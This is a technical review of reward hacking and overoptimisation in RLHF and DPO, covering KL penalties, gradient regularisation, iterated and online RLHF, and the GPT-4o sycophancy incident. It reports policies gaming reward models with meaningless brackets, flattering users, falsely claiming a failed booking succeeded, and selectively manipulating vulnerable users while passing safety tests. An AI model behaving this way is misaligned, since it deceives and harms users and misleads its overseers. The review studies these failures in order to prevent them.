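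The usual training statistics were of little use as warning signs, because within each model size neither the loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied reward was strongly related to its win rate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across RLHF, DPO and selection among finished responses.

An offline policy generates no responses during training, so it cannot find ones that a reward model overrates. But its loss constrains only the gap between two responses, so both can lose probability to other responses. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The policy can minimise the loss by giving A and B half of the probability each, or by giving almost all of it to C, which nobody has judged.

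*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. It can be harmless, as when the probability shifts to a different wording of the same answer. In the experiments on summaries, win rates at first improved while the chosen responses became less likely. But the probability can also shift to the opposite answer. When the researchers trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

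A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a vector for the context by a vector for that token. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors have in common.

In a made-up example with two numbers per token, one for agreement and one for emphasis, "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.2, −1). Adding this difference to the context vector changes the score of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −1.24 and "Yes" by +0.2. If the model starts with probabilities of 85% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", adding it five times lowers "No" to 53% and raises "Yes" to 46%. The loss still falls, because "Never" has almost disappeared.

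Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often. The model wrote both responses to each request, and a judge preferred refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so training often had to favour one refusal over another. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Starting with on-policy data therefore does not prevent displacement when the two responses are too similar.

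Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representations prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the probability of the chosen response, also prevented it but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. An SFT term can hold the chosen response steady without changing how the gap between chosen and rejected responses grows. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that, with such a term, the implied reward of chosen responses stayed within 0.1 of zero, while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the freed probability concentrating on outputs in which a small Pythia model was already confident.

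### Does a KL penalty solve the problem?

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, using a KL penalty was no better for gold reward than stopping training early. Policies with the same KL had the same gold reward whatever the penalty, although those trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

A stronger KL penalty did not remove the length exploit either. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average WebGPT answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but length still explained about 85% of the remaining gain in reward. The simulated judges preferred the answers from ordinary PPO 55% of the time. The penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, whether or not it improves the answer.

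Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for some rewards even a tiny KL budget is too much. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result applies if the rewards of the reference model's responses have a heavy tail, which means that for every t > 0

e^(tx) · P(reward > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

When extreme rewards become rare more slowly than any exponential decay, some policy can reach any average reward, however high, with a KL as close to zero as we like.

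Suppose the reference model's responses have a reward above x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. A new policy behaves the same way, except that it raises the probability of a reward above 10,000 to one in 10,000. Its average reward rises by about 1.5, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.0017 nats. If the reference model's rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL would allow a gain of at most 0.06. If the extreme rewards are errors and true quality has a light tail, the new policy is no better than the old one.

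The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also appeared to have light tails. They searched for token sequences that Starling 7B, an open reward model, would overrate. A policy that gave the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL of over 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Restricting the reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, though it can distort the goal when very large rewards are genuine.

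If errors have light tails and are independent of quality, true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold reward fell in the earlier experiments because errors depended on quality.

Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can make high scores misleading. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy misjudges only responses within one standard deviation of the mean, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. A response that scores 8 is then almost certainly a middling one with a large positive error, because responses of quality 8 are much rarer than middling responses with errors that large.

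### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy where the reward is accurate without tying it to the starting model. They argue that exploits often depend on small details. If a few extra brackets greatly raise the score of a wrong answer, the score must be mistaken, since the answer is no better than before. Around such a sharp peak, small changes in the policy's parameters have a large effect on its average reward. Gradient regularisation penalises this by maximising

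E[R] − γ ‖∇E[R]‖²

where the gradient is taken with respect to the policy's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The training program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference shows how to make the gradient smaller. In one set of runs this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

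They tested it on Qwen 2.5 models. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small language model that was given the correct answer supplied the reward, and the team checked true accuracy separately.

| Training | AlpacaFarm win rate, 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | GSM8K accuracy, 0.5B | 1.5B |
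|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| RL, no regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| RL with gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The unregularised mathematics runs are the clearest example of reward exploitation. The judge's score rose sharply while accuracy collapsed, because the policy had learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew as this began, so its size might serve as an early warning.

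The KL penalty also helped in every column. All the AlpacaFarm runs used early stopping, so the penalty must have had a benefit beyond that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues saw no such added benefit in their own runs.

Resetting the reference model to the current policy during training can have a similar effect to gradient regularisation. On Reddit summaries judged by a gold reward model, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty matched this. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing from resets.

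In theory, resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty, so the improvement must come from the path of training. Ackermann and colleagues found that late in each round the gradient shrank and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The true improvement at a given KL therefore depends partly on how the policy is trained.

Ackermann and colleagues' theory assumes that responses vary continuously and that similar responses have similar true quality. This is questionable in mathematics, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. Gradient regularisation also targets only sharp errors. If the reward is wrong over a broad, flat region, the method could steer the policy towards it, and the small gradient there would be misleading. They did not encounter this problem, but it might arise if a reward model consistently gives higher scores to longer or more agreeable answers.

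## Do fresh labels stop the model from exploiting the reward?

KL penalties and gradient regularisation are meant to keep the policy where an old reward model is still accurate. Iterated RLHF instead retrains the reward model each round on new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. This corrects many of the errors that a policy learns to exploit. It does not help when people themselves prefer the worse answer, which seems to have contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025.

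### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues turned to iterated training because their reward models were least reliable at high scores. To test this, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. The team attributed this to a lack of data, since the original comparisons included few very good responses.

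They therefore gave crowdworkers their best policies to chat with. At each turn, the crowdworker chose between two responses. The team added these choices to the existing data, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those models. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks, which added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 they already had. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

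To check whether the benefit came only from having more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings. The first policy's reward model learned from 44,000 comparisons of an early model's responses. The second policy's reward model also learned from 44,000 comparisons, but these were split evenly between the early model, an early model with best-of-n sampling, and the RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

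This is good evidence from real people that newer comparisons can be more useful than the same number of old ones. But only a third of the mixture came from RLHF policies, so the best-of-n responses may account for some of the gain. Bai and colleagues also think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of the policy.

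The newer comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of the early model's responses, 70% of the best-of-n responses and 67% of the RLHF policies' responses.

Developers can also run DPO in rounds. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a person or an external model labels new responses in each round, and DPO then updates the policy, with the initial model as the reference every time. A similar method from the same period uses the previous round's policy as the reference, which allows drift to add up.

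Recent reports from developers disclose only parts of their training loops. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Each involved new post-training, with SFT on responses from people or existing models followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The post does not say how often OpenAI retrains its reward models or which model's responses people compare. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model that its developers improved over many versions in production. They used a preference reward model and also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

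### Four rounds with a simulated judge

The most detailed test of the choices involved comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy on general instructions from AlpacaFarm. Their proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and they used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers.

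In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better response in each pair, and a new proxy was trained on these choices. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was only 0.0001 per nat, so moving 200 nats from the reference model reduced the reward by 0.02, which did little to stop the policy from exploiting any errors in the proxy.

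| Design choice | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; a sample of fixed size from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward | Newest reward model; average or lowest score from all of them; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with the small reward models |
| Starting policy | SFT model; previous round's policy; a point between the previous round's start and finish | Restarting from the SFT model worked best |

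After one round, the gold reward fell sharply at high KL and turned negative beyond about 200 nats. In later rounds, policies that restarted from the SFT model avoided this steep fall. With pooled data and restarts, the gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed in each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling also gave the reward model more data. By the fourth round it had comparisons on four sets of 1,000 instructions, while the other two options kept the amount constant. Gao and colleagues had found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so the first round's reward model may have been especially easy to exploit. Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the SFT model's responses, so we can't tell how much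 of the gain came from fresh responses and how much from additional labels.

The configuration that used only the newest data tests the effect of freshness more clearly, because its fourth reward model was trained on the same amount of data as its first. The policy trained against the fourth model still performed much better at high KL than the policy trained against the first. Wolf and colleagues ran this configuration with four random seeds and the others with eight.

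Combining several reward models was not a good substitute for pooling the data when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, using the average or lowest of their scores did almost as well as pooling by the fourth round. The larger reward models consistently gave better results.

Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that after long training the policy had less varied responses to learn from. Starting from a point between two earlier policies gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the runs that had overoptimised most severely, so a better reward model may not help a policy that has almost stopped giving good answers.

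Restarting discards useful learning along with the exploit. Wolf and colleagues suspect that their interpolation method could eventually match or outperform restarts. With the larger reward models, it was already catching up.

The average score also did not reflect some of the remaining errors. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the proxy and gold rewards and compared their full distributions. The mismatch shrank as the policy approached the responses in the newest data, then grew again at higher KL. Retraining extends the range in which the reward model is accurate, but a policy that trains for long enough can still leave that range.

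### A policy that influences its own judge

In iterated RLHF, the reward model is retrained on responses that the policy generates. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that ordinary policy training doesn't account for this influence on the reward model, and that repeated rounds of training and retraining can therefore reinforce the reward model's errors.

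Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. The usual objective J(θ, φ) is the average reward minus the KL penalty. If the reward model is retrained whenever the policy changes, its final parameters φ* depend on θ, and the policy's full objective is

F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

A change in θ now affects F in two ways, so its gradient has two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

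REINFORCE and PPO use only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term, the steering term, accounts for how the policy's responses affect the next reward model and how that reward model affects the policy's reward.

To calculate it, we need to know how far φ* moves when θ changes. Retraining minimises a loss L, and at the minimum the slope ∂L/∂φ is zero. After a small change in θ, φ* has to move just enough to keep the slope at zero:

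(∂²L/∂φ²)(dφ*/dθ) + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0

Solving for the unknown gives

dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ (∂²L/∂φ∂θ)

Gauthier and colleagues show that including the steering term is equivalent to changing the reward for each response to

r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

I(x, y) is the response's influence, meaning how far and in what direction the reward model's parameters would move if retraining gave that response slightly more weight. The vector g is the direction of change in those parameters that would most increase the policy's average reward.

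The exact steering term does not necessarily favour better answers. A response earns a bonus if labelling it makes the next reward model more generous to the policy, even if the generosity is undeserved. The practical method, which Gauthier and colleagues call foresighted policy optimisation, replaces g with the gradient of the response's own score and drops the matrix of second derivatives. If the reward model learns a response's true value U by minimising squared error, the bonus becomes

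−(r − U) ‖∇r‖²

where the gradient is taken with respect to φ. This lowers the reward of responses that the reward model overrates and raises the reward of those it underrates. Suppose response A has a score of 8 and a true value of 5, while B has a score and a true value of 7. If ‖∇r‖² is 1 and the bonus has a weight of 0.5, A's adjusted reward is 6.5 and B's is still 7. The policy now learns to prefer B.

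Developers don't know U, so another version compares the reward model's scores before and after its last update. If the update lowered a response's score, the reward model had probably overrated that response. The comparison tends to reveal only errors that retraining has already begun to correct.

### The test on Llama

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to one prompt. Standard iterated RLHF chose the answer with the highest reward, while the corrected methods added the bonus to the reward before choosing. The policy then learned to imitate the chosen answer. The reward model learned from a comparison of that answer with one from a frozen copy of Llama, which also stood in for human judgement.

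After training, Qwen3.5-9B compared the models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Method compared with standard iterated RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the simulated preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| Correction using the last reward-model update | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |

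The first version had an unfair advantage because it consulted the simulated human about all eight candidates before choosing one, while the baseline used that information only to retrain the reward model. The second version had no such advantage, but its lead was small. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, which can only detect an improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for the method being worse, would give about 0.057.

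Each method was trained only once, so the p-value covers variation between questions but not between runs. Training answers had at most 32 tokens, and only the final layer of the reward model was trained. The simulated human scored an answer by the probability the frozen Llama assigned to each token, which is a poor measure of truthfulness. The comparison also leaves out the original model, so it does not show that standard iterated RLHF made the answers worse.

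The collapse is clearer in a toy experiment with a known true reward. Standard training moved the policy towards the best action and then away from it, while the corrected version, which used the true reward to calculate its bonus, stayed close. The theory assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. In a toy experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption was false at all 81 points they checked, although their simplified correction still usually pointed in almost the same direction as the more exact one.

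### Why did fresh labels help in one study and not the other?

Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds improved the reward model, whereas Gauthier and colleagues describe rounds that reinforce its errors. Neither study tested the other's set-up, so the explanation below is an inference from their designs, though it fits the results of both.

The first difference is the reward model's capacity. If the reward model can learn the true reward of every response the policy gives, r equals U after retraining and the steering term disappears. A reward model that is too small may have to make one response's score less accurate to correct another's. In the toy experiment, replacing two layers of 32 units with two layers of 256 largely prevented the collapse. Wolf and colleagues retrained whole reward models and did better with larger ones, while the Llama experiment trained only the final layer.

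The reward model also has to keep training on old comparisons, because the policy can return to an exploit once the comparisons that exposed it have dropped out of the training data. Keeping the full history brought the toy policy close to the best action, but keeping the last 500 examples was not reliably better than keeping only the last one. The Llama reward model trained on each new comparison without revisiting earlier ones, whereas pooling old and new comparisons worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

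Restarts matter because retraining the reward model doesn't undo what the policy has learned. A policy that restarts from the SFT model is trained on the corrected reward before it has learned the old exploit. If the policy instead continues from the previous round, it already gives exploitative responses, and when both responses in a pair are bad, comparing them gives little information about what a good one would look like. Gauthier and colleagues did not test restarts. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, restarting was enough to produce gains even when the reward model learned only from the newest round, so training the reward model this way may be most harmful when the policy also continues without a restart.

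On this evidence, the safest design is to train a reasonably large reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy each round. Bai and colleagues had already used this design.

### Can old labels do the same job?

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They retrain the reward model several times on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy π is more likely to generate. The weight of a pair is

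[π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x)] / [π_ref(y_w | x) · π_ref(y_l | x)]

If the chosen response is now three times as likely as under the SFT model and the rejected one is twice as likely, the pair counts six times as much. The preference probability cancels out of the formula because people's choice between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

Reweighting is useful when the reward model cannot be accurate everywhere, because it directs the model's limited capacity towards the responses that the policy now gives. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the weighted reward model approaches the best one available for the current policy. Ordinary reward modelling may not, even with unlimited data. But reweighting cannot add information about kinds of response missing from the old dataset.

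The method was tested with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, and the proxy was retrained after every 100,000 training samples. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy had a win rate against reference summaries of 62.9% with PPO and 73.6% with the method, averaged over three seeds. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. On short chat responses, the gains for these two models were only about three points.

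The method also makes the previous stage's policy the new anchor for the KL penalty, and this may explain most of the improvement. In a separate run with one seed, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%. Moving the anchor while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Weakening the penalty alone did not match the full method. The group's later work on gradient regularisation found that resetting the anchor helped even more, without changing the reward model.

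The weights could help only a little. Large weights make training noisy, so the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001. A pair that had become a million times more likely would then count at most 1.4% more. The remaining gain may come from these small changes in weight, from retraining the reward model at all, or from chance, since the ablation used only one seed.

### When people reward the wrong thing

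A learned reward can be wrong in two ways. We can write it as

learned reward = true quality + flaws in what people reward + errors of the reward model

Fresh labels reduce the last term. If a reward model gives high scores to answers full of meaningless brackets and people reject those answers, the new comparisons will correct its scores. But if people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the reward model will learn that preference more accurately from more of their labels.

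The gold-model experiments deliberately exclude errors in human judgment by treating the gold model's preferences as the truth. Their results therefore show how well fresh or reweighted labels correct the reward model's errors, but not how well they correct human errors.

Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward honest answers, but did not expect much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred responses that included web addresses, even when the addresses did not work. Another flaw in human judgment is the preference for agreement, which, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, can lead training to punish accurate answers.

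Even a small bias in people's choices can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose people choose an agreeable but false answer over an honest one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfectly trained reward model scores the false answer 0.41 higher. If the reference model gives false answers 30% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives them 96% of the time. Collecting a million more comparisons from the same people would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but would not change the policy.

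### Thumbs-up from ChatGPT users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

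This was OpenAI's early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so it is not known how much that signal contributed.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. A trial that measures whether users like a model's answers will tend to miss sycophancy, because sycophantic answers please users. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

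*CharacterFlywheel* reports several other flaws in user signals. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model thanked them or wished them good night, so the signal rewarded flattery. They rarely rewarded a useful clarifying question, because they waited for the final answer before reacting. The proportion of positive ratings also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict the rating by recognising the activity without judging the response.

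In a small study, these signals had agreed closely with the preference reward model about which versions were better. But after a failed experiment, the developers chose not to train on them directly with online reinforcement learning. They still use them as additional scores for ranking candidate responses in rejection sampling. A signal can be useful for limited selection among existing answers and still be unsafe as a training goal, because the policy can keep changing its answers to score higher on it.

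### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, removed the reward model. Language models acted as users and rated the responses of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the latest version of the policy talked with these simulated users, then trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, a method that learns from individual good and bad responses instead of pairs. The feedback was therefore always fresh, and the policy had no separate reward model to exploit.

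The policy still learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the policy learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** A booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The policy learned to claim success, or to discourage the user from making the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead tended to give better ratings later in the conversation.
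- **Politics.** The policy learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The simulated users in these settings rewarded harmful behaviour by design. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, and that many people in therapy would value difficult truths over encouragement. They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom rewarded encouragement.

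Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The RLHF objective helps explain why feedback from the other 98% did not prevent this. Its optimal policy is calculated separately for each prompt, so if the prompt reveals the type of user, good feedback from one group does not cancel bad feedback from another. The experiment's prompts described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users may be harder to identify, although a long conversation or stored memory could contain similar clues.

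Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. Adding safety data to each round reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could create false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the policy sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

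Asking crowdworkers a different question can sometimes help where collecting more answers to the same question would not. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke their models and choose the more harmful of two responses. The policy could learn from this data what to avoid, but the data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. At one stage, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. The team reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response in future.

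## What happens when both models are updated after every batch?

In iterated RLHF, a policy can spend a whole round learning to exploit an error in the reward model before anyone labels the resulting responses. Fully online RLHF shortens this delay to one small batch. Asghari and colleagues tested this approach in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updating both models after every 64 preference choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their best algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000, though a simulator made all the choices.

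### Four algorithms with the same judge

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's open Gemma family, and training started from an SFT version of it. Asghari and colleagues had 200,000 training prompts and used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, to simulate human annotators. They measured the policy's win rate against the SFT model on 1,000 held-out prompts, as judged by the same simulator.

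They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Responses that the simulator compares | Reward model updates | Uses uncertainty to choose pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The SFT model's | Before policy training only | No |
| Periodic | Those of the most recently refreshed policy | Every 400 batches | No |
| Online | The current policy's | Every batch | No |
| Information-directed | The current policy's | Every batch | Yes |

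The periodic algorithm is a form of iterated RLHF. The last two are fully online and differ mainly in which pairs they send to the simulator.

### One step of the online algorithm

With information-directed exploration, a full step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The algorithm selects one pair of responses per prompt, and the simulator chooses between them. This produces 64 labels.
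3. The reward model trains on the 64 new choices.
4. The policy takes a first gradient step, using scores from the updated reward model.
5. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 new prompts, and the reward model ranks them. For each prompt, the algorithm forms four ordered pairs: highest and lowest, lowest and highest, second-highest and second-lowest, and second-lowest and second-highest.
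6. The training program adds up the gradients from all these pairs, limits the size of the total and takes a second step.

The policy learns by a variant of REINFORCE that works on pairs of responses. Each pair appears in both orders, so each response is reinforced in one order and serves as the comparison in the other.

The reward model, not the simulator, supplies the training signal for the 256 ordered pairs in the second half of the step. This lets 64 labels support far more policy training than they would on their own, but it takes more computation. Each step generates 2,048 responses, or 32 per label, so a run with 20,000 labels generates about 640,000 responses.

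The update also includes a KL penalty, but its reference model is a moving average of the policy's parameters instead of the SFT model, so the penalty does not limit the policy's total drift.

### Choosing which pair to label

A single reward model can't show which comparison would be most useful to label. If it predicts a 50% chance that people prefer one response to another, the two may be equally good, or the model may have learned too little to tell them apart. A label would be valuable only in the second case.

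Asghari and colleagues therefore added an ensemble of 100 small reward heads that all read the same internal representation of a response. Each head combines a "prior" network, whose random weights never change, with a "differential" network, which learns from every batch of choices. The differential networks learn to make up for their different priors on responses like those already compared, so the heads tend to agree on these, but the random priors still make their predictions differ on unfamiliar responses. According to the paper, the ensemble adds well under 5% to the model's nine billion parameters.

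Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head z gives its own probability that the first response wins, and the algorithm picks the pair with the largest variance across heads:

Var_z [σ(r_z(x, y) − r_z(x, y′))]

Suppose all the heads predict 50% for one pair, while for another pair half of them predict 90% and half predict 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A choice on the first pair would be as random as a coin toss, whereas a choice on the second would be evidence about which half of the heads is right. The variance is also 0 when every head predicts 95%, because the heads already agree on the answer.

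In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so choosing between them would show which answer people think is correct. For a reading-comprehension question, the low-variance responses were almost identical sentences, and the high-variance ones supported the same conclusion with different reasoning.

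Asghari and colleagues produced these examples with the ensemble's initial parameters, before it had learned from any choices. At that point the heads disagree mostly because the underlying model represents the two responses differently. The examples show that the rule avoids near-duplicates, which is useful, but not how well it identifies gaps in what the reward model has learned.

### What the choices bought

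All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF with the same number of choices, and information-directed exploration did best. Offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 choices to match what information-directed exploration achieved with 20,000.

This tenfold saving combines the benefits of fresh labels and better-chosen pairs. The information-directed algorithm also replaced the reward model's linear output layer with a small network that has two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its lead over the plain online algorithm might therefore come partly from a more flexible reward model.

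The comparison at 20,000 choices is also a poor test of iterated RLHF, because the periodic algorithm had not yet had its first refresh. That refresh comes after 400 batches of 64 choices, or 25,600 choices, and until then the algorithm collects the same kind of data as offline RLHF. Anthropic's weekly rounds in 2022 each added about 4,400 helpfulness comparisons on average. Rounds of that size might recover much of the benefit of updating after every batch, but Asghari and colleagues did not test them.

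They also tried training the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model, but this was not competitive. This fits the earlier evidence that a reward model makes better use of limited preferences than direct training does. It also fits the design of the online step, which needs a reward model to provide a signal for the additional unlabelled pairs.

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms improve for some number of batches and then "tank", meaning the win rate falls sharply, probably because of how the updates push down poorly rated responses. Their algorithm avoided this by adding a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, to every reinforcement signal. It therefore did not need a lower learning rate, which would have made the policy learn more slowly from each batch. Tanking reduces data efficiency because an online method can't benefit from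 later labels once its policy has collapsed.

In the iterated RLHF experiments, pooling old comparisons and restarting the policy worked best. But the online algorithm succeeded without restarting the policy, and its reward model learned from each new batch as it arrived. One likely reason for its success is capacity, since Asghari and colleagues trained a whole reward model of about nine billion parameters, while the Llama experiment by Gauthier and colleagues trained only a final layer. Larger batches and the nudge may have helped too. No experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

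### The projected thousandfold gain

The paper's most striking figure is a forecast. Asghari and colleagues expect their algorithm with one million choices to match offline RLHF with one billion, a 1,000-fold gain. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to the win rates of each method and extended it:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, a is the number at which the curve passes 50%, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses disappear. Setting the two methods' win rates equal gives

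n_offline ∝ n_online^k, where k = b_online / b_offline

The gain in data efficiency, n_offline/n_online, therefore grows in proportion to n_online^(k−1). For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, k must be about 2.2. If k were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230, so a modest error in the fitted slopes would change the forecast severalfold.

The offline curve also has to be extrapolated from 200,000 choices, where the data end, to a billion, which is 5,000 times as many. Even the million choices for the online method exceed the number of training prompts, so developers would need new prompts or several comparisons per prompt. The formula assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%.

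The team's earlier work provides some evidence against such smooth growth. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) trained only a reward model and left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, an exploration rule selected two, and a simulator based on Gemini Pro chose between them. At test time, the reward model picked the best of 100 new responses. All the win-rate curves appeared to level off, which the researchers attributed to the reward model's limited capacity.

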